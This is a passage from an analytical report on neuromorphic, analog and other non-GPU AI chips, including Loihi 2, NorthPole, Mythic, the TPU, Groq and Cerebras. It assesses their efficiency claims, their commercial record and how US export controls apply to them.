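Feed-forward networks, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction, gained much less. Deep ones needed more time steps to reach full accuracy. Large ones had to spread over several chips, and the links between chips carried about a thirtieth as much data as the links inside them. Even some of the good results came with lower accuracy. Davies (2019) reported that Loihi recognised spoken keywords with 5 to 10 times less energy than the closest conventional network, but got 90.6% right instead of 92.7%. Davies and colleagues concluded that conventional feed-forward networks "show modest if any benefit on Loihi". The large models that concern compute governance also consist mostly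 of dense arithmetic and are too big for one chip.

Better manufacturing did not remove these problems. Davies and colleagues reported that memory built into a processor costs around 100 times as much per bit as ordinary memory chips, so a design that keeps all its memory on the chip becomes very expensive for large models. They expected the first commercial uses to be in sensors, robots and other small devices. They also complained that the software tools were fragmented, as users of the 1990s machines had. More money might have helped with the software, since Loihi had a research project's modest budget. Its developers regarded their results as a lower bound on what the design could do.

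### A small language model on Loihi 2

Intel has since combined up to 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a system called Hala Point, which has up to a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of a modern language model on this hardware, which used a much smaller system. The researchers, from Intel Labs, the University of Groningen and the University of California, Santa Cruz, took an existing model with 370 million weights. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. The main part of the model filled 24 chips, and the output layer would have needed seven more. At that density, the whole of Hala Point would hold a model of about 14 billion weights, far fewer than its synapse count suggests.

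Loihi 2 generated 41.5 tokens per second and used 405 millijoules per token. For comparison, the researchers ran two conventional models, with 400 and 500 million weights, on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. These models generated at most about 15 tokens per second and used at least 719 millijoules per token. So Loihi 2 was almost three times as fast and used a little over half the energy per token.

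That is a real but modest gain, and the comparison was not quite like for like. The Jetson models used 16-bit arithmetic, and the larger one averaged 51% on a set of language tests, against about 40% for the model on Loihi 2. The Loihi figures also left out the layers that turn words into numbers and back. The researchers called their results preliminary and expected to improve them. They had first estimated 59 millijoules per token by scaling up from a single chip, but the figure they measured on the 24-chip system was almost seven times as high.

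Abreu and colleagues also compared Loihi 2 with an H100 running the same model. When generating text for one user, which gives a GPU too little to do, the H100 was about a third as fast as Loihi 2 and used about 24 times as much energy per token. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, which lets a GPU work on many tokens at once, the H100 was nearly 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used about a quarter of the energy.

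### What IBM kept in NorthPole

NorthPole, IBM's successor to TrueNorth, is also digital and puts memory beside each of its small cores. But its cores exchange ordinary whole numbers of two, four or eight bits instead of spikes, so it can run a standard network once somebody has reduced the precision of the network's numbers. GlobalFoundries makes the chip on a 12-nanometre process, so IBM does not depend on TSMC or Samsung to make it.

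IBM's 2024 test, in which NorthPole appeared 73 times as efficient as an H100 serving a single user, used a model with three billion weights. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model with eight billion. The larger model needed 84 cards and served 28 users at once, with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. Its weights take up only about 4 of the cards' combined 16 gigabytes of memory. Much of the rest holds a running record of every user's conversation, and when the researchers doubled the maximum conversation length, the number of users fell to 14.

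The six servers produced about 10,000 tokens per second and drew 10 kilowatts, or about one token per joule, down from the 2024 figure of 42. Part of the drop comes from the model, which is larger and uses eight-bit numbers for intermediate results. The 2024 figure also counted only the power used by the cards, whereas the new one includes the rest of each server and its cooling. DeBole and colleagues did not measure a GPU on the same task, so their results do not show how much of the 73-fold lead would remain.

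IBM's researchers estimate that a model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks, fewer than the 640 that the 2024 test would suggest. But NorthPole can't replace GPUs entirely, because it only runs finished models. The eight-billion-weight model lost accuracy when the researchers reduced its precision, so they retrained it for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs, after which it matched the original on average. NorthPole was still a research prototype in late 2025.

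### Whether the chips failed at their own aims

Defenders of neuromorphic chips say that the chips were never meant for training or running large models. Davies and colleagues call it a misconception that spiking chips are designed to speed up standard deep learning. Engineers had sensing, robotics and similar tasks in mind, and the evidence for the chips is better there. When a robot arm had to adapt to a heavy object, Loihi's energy-delay product was about a hundredth of a CPU's. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) found Loihi 2 at least three times as energy-efficient as a Jetson at removing noise from live audio, but notes that the Jetson's program was not fully optimised. At least five companies were bringing to market cameras that output only changes in a scene, an idea from early neuromorphic research.

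The record on simulating brains is weaker. Researchers use the chips for this; for example, *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) deals with the wiring of a fruit fly's brain. But Davies and colleagues say that SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, two large European systems built for the purpose, struggled to become practical tools for neuroscientists.

AI accelerators now compete with neuromorphic chips even at simulating spiking networks. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a simulation of a piece of cortex on chips from the AI hardware company Graphcore. The simulation used about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, not far above the record estimate of 9 for reprogrammable chips. TrueNorth uses some 500 times less, at 26 picojoules, but its neurons accept only 256 inputs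 each, while those in the simulated cortex connect to 3,880 others on average.

The companies' ambitions also went beyond research. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* describes TrueNorth's main purpose as running existing speech and image recognition with very little energy, which is close to ordinary deep learning. In Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, Mike Davies, who led the project, spoke of plans for "wide-ranging disruptive commercial applications". The defence is therefore stronger for Loihi than for TrueNorth. Where it holds, it is a reason not to count the chip as a failed competitor to GPUs when estimating a new challenger's chances, and equally not to expect the 100-fold gains from robot arms and route-finding to carry over to frontier AI.

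## Mythic's analog processors

Analog in-memory computing is designed for dense arithmetic, which spiking chips handle poorly. The US company Mythic has long pursued this approach. *Mythic Multiplies In A Flash* traces the company to 2012, when its founders, Dave Fick and Mike Henry, worked at the University of Michigan on a military-funded project for surveillance drones. Mythic stores weights as electric charge in flash memory, as Intel's ETANN did a generation earlier.

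### How a flash array multiplies

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that can hold electrons for years. The stored charge changes how easily current flows through the transistor, so the cell acts somewhat like an adjustable resistor. A chip built from such cells computes one layer of a network in five steps:

1. Before the chip goes into use, someone writes the trained weights into the cells as conductances.
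2. Digital-to-analog converters turn the layer's inputs into voltages and apply one voltage to each row of cells.
3. Each cell multiplies its row's voltage by its own conductance, and the resulting currents add up on a wire that the whole column shares.
4. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the wire turns the total current back into a number.
5. Digital circuits do the remaining work, such as setting negative totals to zero, and pass the results to the next layer.

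Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and the two cells in a column have conductances of 10 and 30 nanosiemens. The cells pass 2 and 3 nanoamps, so the column's wire carries the sum, 5 nanoamps. A neighbouring column with conductances of 20 and 5 nanosiemens receives the same voltages and simultaneously produces 4.5 nanoamps. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent a negative weight by subtracting one cell's current from another's.

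Mythic's arrays are much larger. WikiChip Fuse's *Analog AI Startup Mythic To Compute And Scale In Flash* describes a design in which each array multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix within a few microseconds. A small digital processor and some ordinary memory sit beside each array.

### Where the energy and accuracy go

A flash array saves the energy of moving weights, which Fick, in *Mythic @ Hot Chips 2018*, counted among the main costs of a digital chip. The inputs and outputs still have to move, and they now need conversion as well. For an array with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs, the average energy per multiply-accumulate is

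$$e = e_c + \frac{e_D}{M} + \frac{e_A}{N},$$

where $e_c$ is the energy used in the cell, $e_D$ the energy to convert one input into a voltage, and $e_A$ the energy to convert one output current into a number. A larger array spreads the conversion costs over more multiplications, but it also makes the ADC's job harder. An exact sum of 1,000 products of eight-bit numbers can need 26 bits. Each extra bit of converter precision typically at least doubles the energy, so designers accept a rounded total.

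Mythic's own figures suggest that the circuitry around the analog memory cells uses most of the chip's power. *Analog In-Memory Subthreshold Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Fick, Blaauw and colleagues, 2018) estimated 0.012 picojoules per multiply-accumulate for an early test chip. The M1, the chip customers can get today, performs 25 trillion operations per second (TOPS) at three to four watts, according to Mythic. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, that is at least 0.24 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, or 20 times the test chip's estimate. If the M1's cells matched that estimate, they would use about 5% of its power, and the rest would go to conversion, digital processing, on-chip memory and communication. DCVC, Mythic's lead investor, puts the number of analog-to-digital converters on the first-generation chip at nearly 20,000 in *Mythic raises $125M to break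 through AI's power wall*.

Energy is also used outside the chip. Mythic (2021) offered a card with 16 chips that delivered 400 TOPS at 75 watts, or 5.3 TOPS per watt, compared with 8.3 for a single chip at three watts.

Accuracy suffers because the currents are tiny. According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026), the flash cell that Mythic has licensed for its next chips stores up to eight bits, or 256 levels, and passes a current of a few nanoamps. If the largest current is 5 nanoamps, neighbouring levels are only 0.02 nanoamps apart, so a little noise or leaked charge can turn one weight into another. Random errors partly cancel when 1,000 currents are added, but a change in temperature shifts many cells in the same direction, so the chip has to correct for that separately. ITPro's *Mythic launches power-sipping AI chip* reported that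 developers also have to retrain their networks to run on the analog hardware.

Flash also wears out, and Microchip rates the cell for 100,000 rewrites. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and at one update per second a cell would reach its limit in about 28 hours. Engineers could collect many small updates in digital memory and write them to the flash occasionally, but this would bring back much of the data movement that the design is meant to avoid. Mythic therefore sells its chips for inference. Even during inference, a language model's running record of each conversation keeps changing and has to sit in ordinary memory.

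### Claims and events since 2017

Mythic's claimed lead shrank as its first chip approached the market and grew again once the company had a new design to promote. eeNews Europe's *Machine learning chip startup raises $9 million* reported the company's promise of 50 times the battery life of competitors, but complained that it was unclear which competitors Mythic meant. Merritt (2018), in *Startup Maps AI into Flash Array*, wrote of cutting power "by perhaps two orders of magnitude". Fick (2019) claimed a more than tenfold gain over digital chips. Electronic Design's *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI* (2020) gave the figure as "up to 10 times" for the first product, the M1108. Mythic (2025) claimed a 100-fold advantage over the best GPUs, and Mythic's *Enterprise LLM Inference* now claims 1,300-fold over Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia GPUs after the H100.

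In between, the company nearly failed. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quotes its head of engineering, Ty Garibay, as writing that it "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue". Four months later, old and new investors put in another $13 million, according to *Mythic revived* (2023).

Mythic also fell behind schedule. It had projected volume shipments for mid-2018, but SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that by May 2021 the company had sent customers only samples and evaluation kits of the M1108. Its second chip, the M1076, was still not in production when Anderson described it in *Mythic AI chip leverages analogue technology*.

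| Date | Claim or event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $9 million raised; 50 times the battery life of unnamed competitors | eeNews Europe |
| 2018 | Test chip on a 130 nm process; 900 nanowatts measured, 0.012 picojoules per multiply-accumulate estimated | Fick and colleagues |
| May 2018 | Hoped-for power saving of about 100-fold | Merritt |
| 2019 | More than tenfold gain over digital chips; $86 million raised so far | Fick |
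| November 2020 | First product, the M1108, on a 40 nm process: 35 TOPS at about 4 watts | SiliconANGLE |
| June 2021 | M1076: 25 TOPS at 3 watts, "up to 10x less power" than a typical GPU or similar chip | Mythic |
| Late 2021 | M1076 under evaluation; shipping expected in the second half of 2022 | Anderson |
| November 2022 | Cash apparently gone after $165.2 million raised | Manners |
| March 2023 | $13 million of new money, for a total of $178 million | *Mythic revived* |
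| December 2025 | $125 million raised; 120 TOPS per watt, 100 times the best GPUs | Mythic |
| March 2026 | Flash cell licensed for the next chips; the 100-fold gain is a target | Microchip |
| 2026 | M1 on offer at 25 TOPS and 3 to 4 watts; 1,300-fold gain over Blackwell claimed for data centres | Mythic |

Mythic's funding rounds add up to about $303 million. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gave the total as "more than $175 million", which is roughly what the company had raised by 2023.

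### How the first chips compared with others on sale

All of Mythic's performance figures come from the company or its backers. In 2021, one of its executives told SiliconANGLE that the M1108 was somewhat comparable to Nvidia's Xavier AGX, released in 2018 as a small computer for robots and other devices. Nvidia rated Xavier at 32 TOPS and up to 30 watts. By Mythic's figures, the M1108 could perform about eight times as many operations per watt, so the tenfold claim was reasonable for that comparison.

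Peak figures overstate how much useful work both chips can do. Electronic Design reported that the M1108 could process 870 images per second with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion multiply-accumulates per image, so at that rate the chip does about 7 TOPS of useful work, a fifth of its peak.

By the second half of 2022, when Mythic expected to ship the M1076, Nvidia had begun selling Xavier's successor, AGX Orin, so Orin is the right comparison. Nvidia rated it at up to 275 TOPS and 60 watts, or 4.6 TOPS per watt. The M1076's 8.3 TOPS per watt was less than twice that. Nvidia's figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero. Without skipping, the M1076 was about 3.6 times as efficient as Orin. Either way, Mythic had lost more than half of its lead to a newer mainstream product, much as the shrinking-lead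 formula predicts.

Orin was also a complete computer that could run much larger networks, while the M1076 needed a host computer to control it. Mythic still had an advantage in very small devices. A security camera may have only two or three watts to spare for AI, and an AGX Orin needs at least 15. But that is a much narrower market than the claims of 2017 and 2018 suggested. Garibay's account also implies that Mythic had sold few chips by November 2022.

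The M1 has the same headline speed and power as the M1076 and appears to be the same chip under a new name. Mythic now says the chip uses a hundredth of a GPU's power. In 2021 the company claimed a tenth, so it is presumably now comparing the chip with a much larger GPU.

### Checking the 100-fold claim

DCVC says the 120 TOPS per watt are "measured performance metrics, validated in production silicon", but the M1 delivers six to eight TOPS per watt. Microchip's wording, that the next chips "are targeted to be" up to 100 times as efficient as GPUs, fits the evidence better.

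The advertised 120 TOPS per watt also seems to include little of the energy used by the rest of the chip. Mythic's 2025 announcement gives the energy of one multiply-accumulate as 17 femtojoules (0.017 picojoules). A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so this works out to 118 TOPS per watt, almost exactly the advertised figure. Unless the 17 femtojoules already include some of the energy used elsewhere on the chip, the advertised figure covers only the multiply-accumulates. Mythic also describes the 17 femtojoules as 1,000 times better than a GPU and the 120 TOPS per watt as 100 times better, although the two figures represent practically the same efficiency.

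Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, has acknowledged that its analog technology needs digital help. In an interview with Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, he called the technology "a matrix multiplier at the moment" and said that this covers 95% of the problem. If the 95% refers to energy and the other 5% still runs on a GPU as before, even making multiplication 1,000 times as efficient makes the whole task only about 20 times as efficient. To make the whole task 100 times as efficient, Mythic would also have to do the remaining 5% with less than a fifth of the energy it uses now. This helps explain why Mythic bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors.

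Mythic's data-centre claims are harder for customers to test. Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up* introduces Vanguard, a chip due in 2027 for language models and other uses. Each analog die has 30 million computing cells. At one weight per cell, a trillion-weight model would need more than 33,000 dies, and the 1,024 chiplets Mythic suggests for a large language-model system would hold about 31 billion weights. Mythic says its internal benchmarks on trillion-weight models showed up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs. Since Vanguard is not yet on sale, these benchmarks were presumably simulations.

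### What success would have meant for governance

A factory in Japan made Mythic's first chips on a 40-nanometre process. The company presented this as a benefit, and AIwire's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* (2021) quotes it calling the technology "cheaper and older". Many factories can make chips of that generation without EUV machines, so if the M1 had succeeded, export controls on the most advanced equipment would not have stopped a country from copying it.

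But an M1 holds only 80 million weights. Storing a trillion-weight model would take 12,500 of them, and they could not train it. Even if Mythic had succeeded, a frontier developer would still have needed mainstream accelerators. Mythic's chips would have improved image recognition in cameras and drones, which matters to armed forces, and Lockheed Martin is among the company's investors.

Mythic gives up part of the manufacturing advantage by moving towards language models. Vanguard's analog die uses a 28-nanometre process at GlobalFoundries, but its digital die uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which depends on EUV. A country without access to TSMC could make the digital die in an older factory, but the die would use more energy. Because the non-analog 5% matters so much, the country could lose much of the promised gain.

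If the 1,300-fold claim came true anyway, it would weaken controls on running models much more than controls on training them. Mythic says its hardware could do the work of a 7.5-gigawatt data-centre campus with 6 megawatts. A state with a capable open-weight model could then run it on a very large scale without building conspicuous power plants. Inspectors would have to look for the chips instead. Restricting access to the flash technology would not be easy, because the world's ten largest contract chipmakers already have licences for it, according to Microchip.

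Governments have some influence over such companies apart from export controls. Mythic needed clearance from German foreign-investment authorities to complete the Videantis purchase, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), the law firm that advised it.

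## Google's TPU, Groq and Cerebras: new chips that did reach the market

Google, Groq and Cerebras each designed an AI chip that differed a good deal from the hardware of its day and brought it into commercial use. These chips show that challengers don't always lose, despite the failures of CNAPS, TrueNorth and Mythic. They also give some evidence about what happens to export controls when a challenger succeeds.

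### How Google's TPU got ahead

Google began discussing special AI hardware in 2006 but decided against it for years. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young et al., 2017) says that the few programs that could have used it ran practically free on spare capacity in Google's data centres. In 2013, however, the company projected that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It bought ordinary GPUs for training and rushed to build its own inference chip, which was meant to give ten times as much performance for the money as a GPU. Google designed, built and installed the first TPUs in 15 months and began using them in 2015.

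The TPU uses a systolic array, as did SYNAPSE-1, which Jouppi and colleagues list among its forerunners. The TPU's array has 256 by 256 multipliers for eight-bit whole numbers. At 700 million clock cycles per second, these 65,536 multipliers can do 46 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, about 9,000 times the peak of the SYNAPSE-1 prototype. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives the official figure of 92 TOPS.

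Google tested the chip on six of its own production networks, which represented 95% of its inference work. On average, weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on an Nvidia K80 card and 29 times as fast as an Intel Haswell server processor. The TPU ranged from no faster than the Nvidia processor on one network to 60 times as fast on another.

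The paper's best-known energy figure, 30 to 80 times as much performance per watt, leaves out the power used by the chip's server. With the server included, the TPU was 14 to 16 times as efficient as the K80 GPU and 17 to 34 times as efficient as the Haswell CPU. Including the server removed nearly half of the lead over the GPU, but the remaining lead was still very large, and Google had measured it on work it was actually doing.

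The K80 was a rather weak chip to compare the TPU with, though. It went on sale in late 2014 and was made on a 28-nanometre process, like the TPU, but its basic design dated from 2012 and had no fast eight-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's P40, released in 2016 on a newer process, had it. In rated peak speed per watt, the TPU was about 66 times ahead of the K80 but only 6.5 times ahead of the P40. Jouppi and colleagues reply that nobody could buy a P40 in early 2015, and that the K80's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. Both points are fair, but comparing the TPU with the P40 instead of the K80 still removes about nine-tenths of its lead in rated peak speed per watt.

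### Why it helped to be the customer

Google did not need to find buyers for the TPU. It knew roughly how much voice search traffic to expect, so it could judge whether the design cost was justified before starting. The small companies of the 1990s, and later Mythic, had to pay for a design first and then find buyers.

It also knew exactly what the chip had to do. One of the six networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds in 99% of cases. To meet that limit, the K80 had to work in small batches and reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. An outside chip designer might not have known about the limit. The strictness of the response-time requirements surprised Google's own engineers.

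Software was less of an obstacle than usual because Google had written TensorFlow, the framework its developers used to build their networks. Each network took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code, which developers could move to the TPU without rewriting. The chip plugged into Google's existing servers like a GPU. All this saved time, and a new chip that takes 15 months loses much less of its lead than one that takes eight years, as Mythic's did from the company's founding to its first product.

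Later TPUs have no such lead in speed. ServerNews' *Anthropic купит сотни тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Google TPU напрямую у Broadcom* reports estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Ironwood, a recent TPU, is about 10% behind Nvidia's GB200 in peak speed and memory bandwidth but costs about 44% less to own and run. By these estimates, Ironwood provides 1.6 times as much peak computing for the money, partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Google has stayed close to Nvidia by repeatedly releasing new generations, whereas the shrinking-lead formula is based on the assumption that a challenger cannot do this.

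Other companies now want TPUs too. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic has ordered several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, to use alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI said in late October that it plans to buy TPUs, and that Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them.

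### Groq and Cerebras put the weights on the chip

Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, is one of the TPU paper's co-authors. His company and Cerebras both started in 2016, and both ended up attacking the same bottleneck. A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the hardware has to read all the weights the model is using. If those weights take up $m$ bytes and memory delivers $b$ bytes per second, a chip serving one user can produce at most about

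$$r = \frac{b}{m}$$

tokens per second, unless it uses tricks such as guessing several tokens ahead. Nvidia's B200 reads its high-bandwidth memory at about 8 terabytes per second. With 70 billion one-byte weights, that allows about 114 tokens per second.

Groq kept the weights in static random-access memory (SRAM), which is much faster and sits among the arithmetic circuits, but takes up a lot of silicon. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) puts the SRAM capacity at hundreds of megabytes per chip, so a big model needs a great many chips.

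Cerebras makes one large chip from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into many chips, so data can cross it without passing through slow links between chips. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Cerebras (2026) says its current processor has 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, 2,625 times the B200's.

The speedup users see is far smaller than that factor. In its prospectus, Cerebras claims answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based systems on open models, and cites the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for its claim to be the fastest on the market. Techzine's *AI chipmaker Cerebras wants to go public after multiple delays* reports a claim of 21 times the speed of Nvidia's DGX Blackwell system, but also a benchmark in which the model Llama 4 Maverick ran 2.5 times as fast. It does not say who ran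 that test. The speedup is smaller because other delays limit the speed once reading the weights takes almost no time, and because an operator can also spread the reading over several GPUs. A speedup of 2.5 to 15 times is still worth paying for if a programmer is waiting for the answer.

The drawback of both designs is their limited memory capacity. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill 23 of Cerebras's wafers or nearly 2,000 of the newest Groq chips, before counting any memory for users' conversations. About six B200s could hold it. Both designs now work beside GPUs. Nvidia plans to combine Groq's chips with its Vera Rubin processors, and CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026) reports that Cerebras's cloud uses AMD graphics processors to read prompts. Intel's test of Loihi 2 against an H100 pointed to a similar division of labour.

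### How well the two companies have done

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, and its founders admit in the prospectus that these "struggled to find a home". Revenue grew from $24.6 million in 2022 to $510 million in 2025, but Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* calculates that 86% of the 2025 figure came from two related organisations in the United Arab Emirates, the AI research university MBZUAI and the technology group G42. In January 2026 Cerebras announced a deal worth more than $20 billion to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing.

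Investors have been less confident since Cerebras went public in May. By 12 November its shares had fallen 47% from their initial price, although they rose sharply after the company forecast adjusted revenue of $940 million to $960 million for 2026 and announced Microsoft as a customer. Cerebras is also shifting from selling hardware to renting out computing power. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $141.9 million from cloud and other services, up 265% in a year, while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million.

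Groq reached a large market through its main competitor. In December 2025 it licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, and Ross and other leading staff moved there. The licence is not exclusive, and Groq still runs its own cloud service. CNBC gave the price as $20 billion, while *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, gave it as $17 billion. Either figure is more than double Groq's previous valuation of about $7 billion. By August 2026, Nvidia was making the new version of Groq's chip in volume (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*). The design succeeded, but customers did not gain a new independent supplier comparable in size to Nvidia.

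### What the successful chips had in common

These chips all use digital arithmetic, are made in established chip factories, run existing models, and have had at least one very large buyer. The table compares them with the earlier challengers.

| Chip | Arithmetic | Manufacturing | Running existing models | Large buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Digital | 28 nm at first; now TSMC | Yes, from TensorFlow | Google, then Anthropic |
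| Groq | Digital | Samsung, 4 nm (newest chip) | Yes, after compiling | Nvidia, as licensee |
| Cerebras | Digital | TSMC, 5 nm, whole wafers | Yes, from PyTorch | G42 and MBZUAI, then OpenAI |
| CNAPS | Digital | Ordinary process, with spare processors | Users had to adapt their programs | None |
| TrueNorth, Loihi | Digital, with spikes | 28 nm; Intel's own factories | Only after redesign or conversion | None; mostly research |
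| NorthPole | Digital, low precision | GlobalFoundries, 12 nm | Yes, but may need retraining | None yet |
| Mythic M1 | Analog, with digital support | 40 nm, with flash memory | Only after retraining | None known |

Software and buyers separate the successful chips from the failures better than the first two conditions do. CNAPS and Loihi were digital and came from ordinary factories, but neither found a big market. Cerebras reached the market even though it had to solve manufacturing problems that had stopped every earlier attempt to sell wafer-sized chips. Its compiler accepts models written in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, whereas TrueNorth's users had to redesign their networks.

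A large buyer can be a result of a chip's success as well as a cause. Google's own demand clearly came before the TPU, since it was the reason for the project. G42 started buying from Cerebras when the company was still very small, early enough to affect its success. Nvidia's licence came nine years after Groq's founding and looks more like a result of Groq having a design that already worked.

Digital arithmetic may still have mattered indirectly. A digital chip gives the same answer every time, so a customer can move a model to it without checking for drift or noise. Its designers can also move the design to a better manufacturing process fairly easily. Mythic's analog arrays need retrained networks and a special memory cell, which makes the software condition harder to meet.

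### Who makes them, and who may buy them

None of these companies manufactures its own chips. TSMC makes Google's TPUs and is Cerebras's only source of wafers. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that switching manufacturers would take substantial extra development. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* says that Samsung makes the newest Groq chip on a 4-nanometre process. All of this production depends on ASML's EUV machines, so a country without them could not simply copy the current designs.

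Memory is a partial exception. Current TPUs use export-controlled high-bandwidth memory, but Groq and Cerebras chips don't. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on a 14-nanometre process, which doesn't require EUV. Each chip held about 230 megabytes in memory, so storing a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 4,300 chips. A country cut off from high-bandwidth memory could try a similar design for inference, but it would need much more silicon and power.

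Cerebras's sales to the Gulf are the best evidence that export controls reach an unusual chip design. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to more countries, including the Emirates. The requirements covered parts of Cerebras's machines. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* reports that the company already had a licence to sell its CS-2 system there when it first filed to go public in 2024. By May 2026 it had licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI. Cerebras and these customers must take strict security measures to prevent diversion, and BIS can revoke a licence even after Cerebras has built the machines.

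A different part of the US government, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviewed G42's minority stake in Cerebras. EnterpriseAM reports that the committee worried that G42's links with Chinese technology companies could undermine export controls. The review delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reports that the company announced a settlement in March 2025, after G42's stake had become non-voting. Cerebras got so much of its revenue from the Emirates that it could hardly ignore either office.

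These episodes show that the rules applied and that the company sought permission, but not whether the conditions would stop a determined customer from passing computing power on to others. According to Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion*, G42 also kept a large part of its capacity in the United States, on a network of Cerebras machines that it used to train its Arabic language model, Jais. A government can inspect hardware on its own soil, but a rule about shipping chips does not cover a foreign customer who uses them remotely. Cerebras tells investors that it is watching a US bill on remote access.

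It is unclear whether US export rules restrict sales of Groq's chip to China. In March 2026 two sources told Reuters that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for sale there, and one of them said the chips were not downgraded versions. In August, Tom's Hardware relayed a claim by The Information that the unchanged chip already met US export rules for China. Nvidia denied the report. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has "no LPU sales in the China market today" (LPU is Groq's name for its processor), and Nvidia also said it planned no version for China. The denial doesn't settle whether the chip would be legal to sell there. If it would, thresholds written with GPUs in mind have failed to cover an advanced inference chip. The US government could still change the thresholds, and it would have one American seller and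 one manufacturer to deal with.

Faster chips have not made these projects easy to hide either. OpenAI's order from Cerebras is for 750 megawatts, and Anthropic's from Google is for several gigawatts. CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026) reports that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, blamed delays in the OpenAI deal on shortages of land and power, not on chip manufacturing. Buyers have used better chips to do more computing, at least in an open market where nobody is trying to hide.

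A new chip can therefore succeed commercially and remain governable. It is doubtful how far this applies to analog chips, because the TPU, Groq and Cerebras chips stayed within reach of the controls partly for the reasons that made them good products. Fitting more digital multipliers and SRAM on a chip requires small transistors, so the designers turned to TSMC and Samsung. Regulators can also count a digital chip's operations much as they count a GPU's. An analog chip that succeeded by Mythic's original route would not need such advanced factories.

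## How US export rules define a controlled AI chip

Whether US law counts the operations of an analog or photonic chip depends on the wording of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. The relevant entries are 3A090, which covers AI chips, 4A090, which covers computers that contain them, and 4A004, which covers some unusual kinds of computer.

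### Neural and optical computers on the control list

The US export control list has included neuromorphic-type machines for at least 25 years, although Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal worried that export controls might miss neuromorphic chips entirely. In 2001, entry 4A004 in *Category 4*, the list's chapter on computers, covered "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers", with no minimum speed. The neighbouring entry for ordinary digital computers mostly applied above 6,500 million theoretical operations per second, a threshold the government had to keep raising as computers improved.

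The 2001 list also had an entry for hybrid computers, which combine analog and digital circuits. A computer could qualify by having at least 32 channels of analog-to-digital conversion with at least 14 bits of precision, which is more precision than an analog AI chip would normally use. The only such entry that remains covers hybrid computers for missile design.

Entry 4A004 is still in force, and still has no minimum speed, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It requires a licence for China, among other destinations. But its definitions are narrower than the names suggest:

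- In a systolic array computer, the flow of data must be "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". Google's TPU contains what engineers call a systolic array, but its users can't rearrange its logic gates, so it probably doesn't qualify.
- A neural computer imitates neurons, and its hardware can change the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data". Loihi, which can change its own weights, fits this fairly well. TrueNorth imitates neurons but can't learn, so its status is less clear.
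- An optical computer represents data with light, and its logic elements are based on "directly coupled optical devices". A photonic processor that converts its signals back to electricity after each multiplication may fall outside this.

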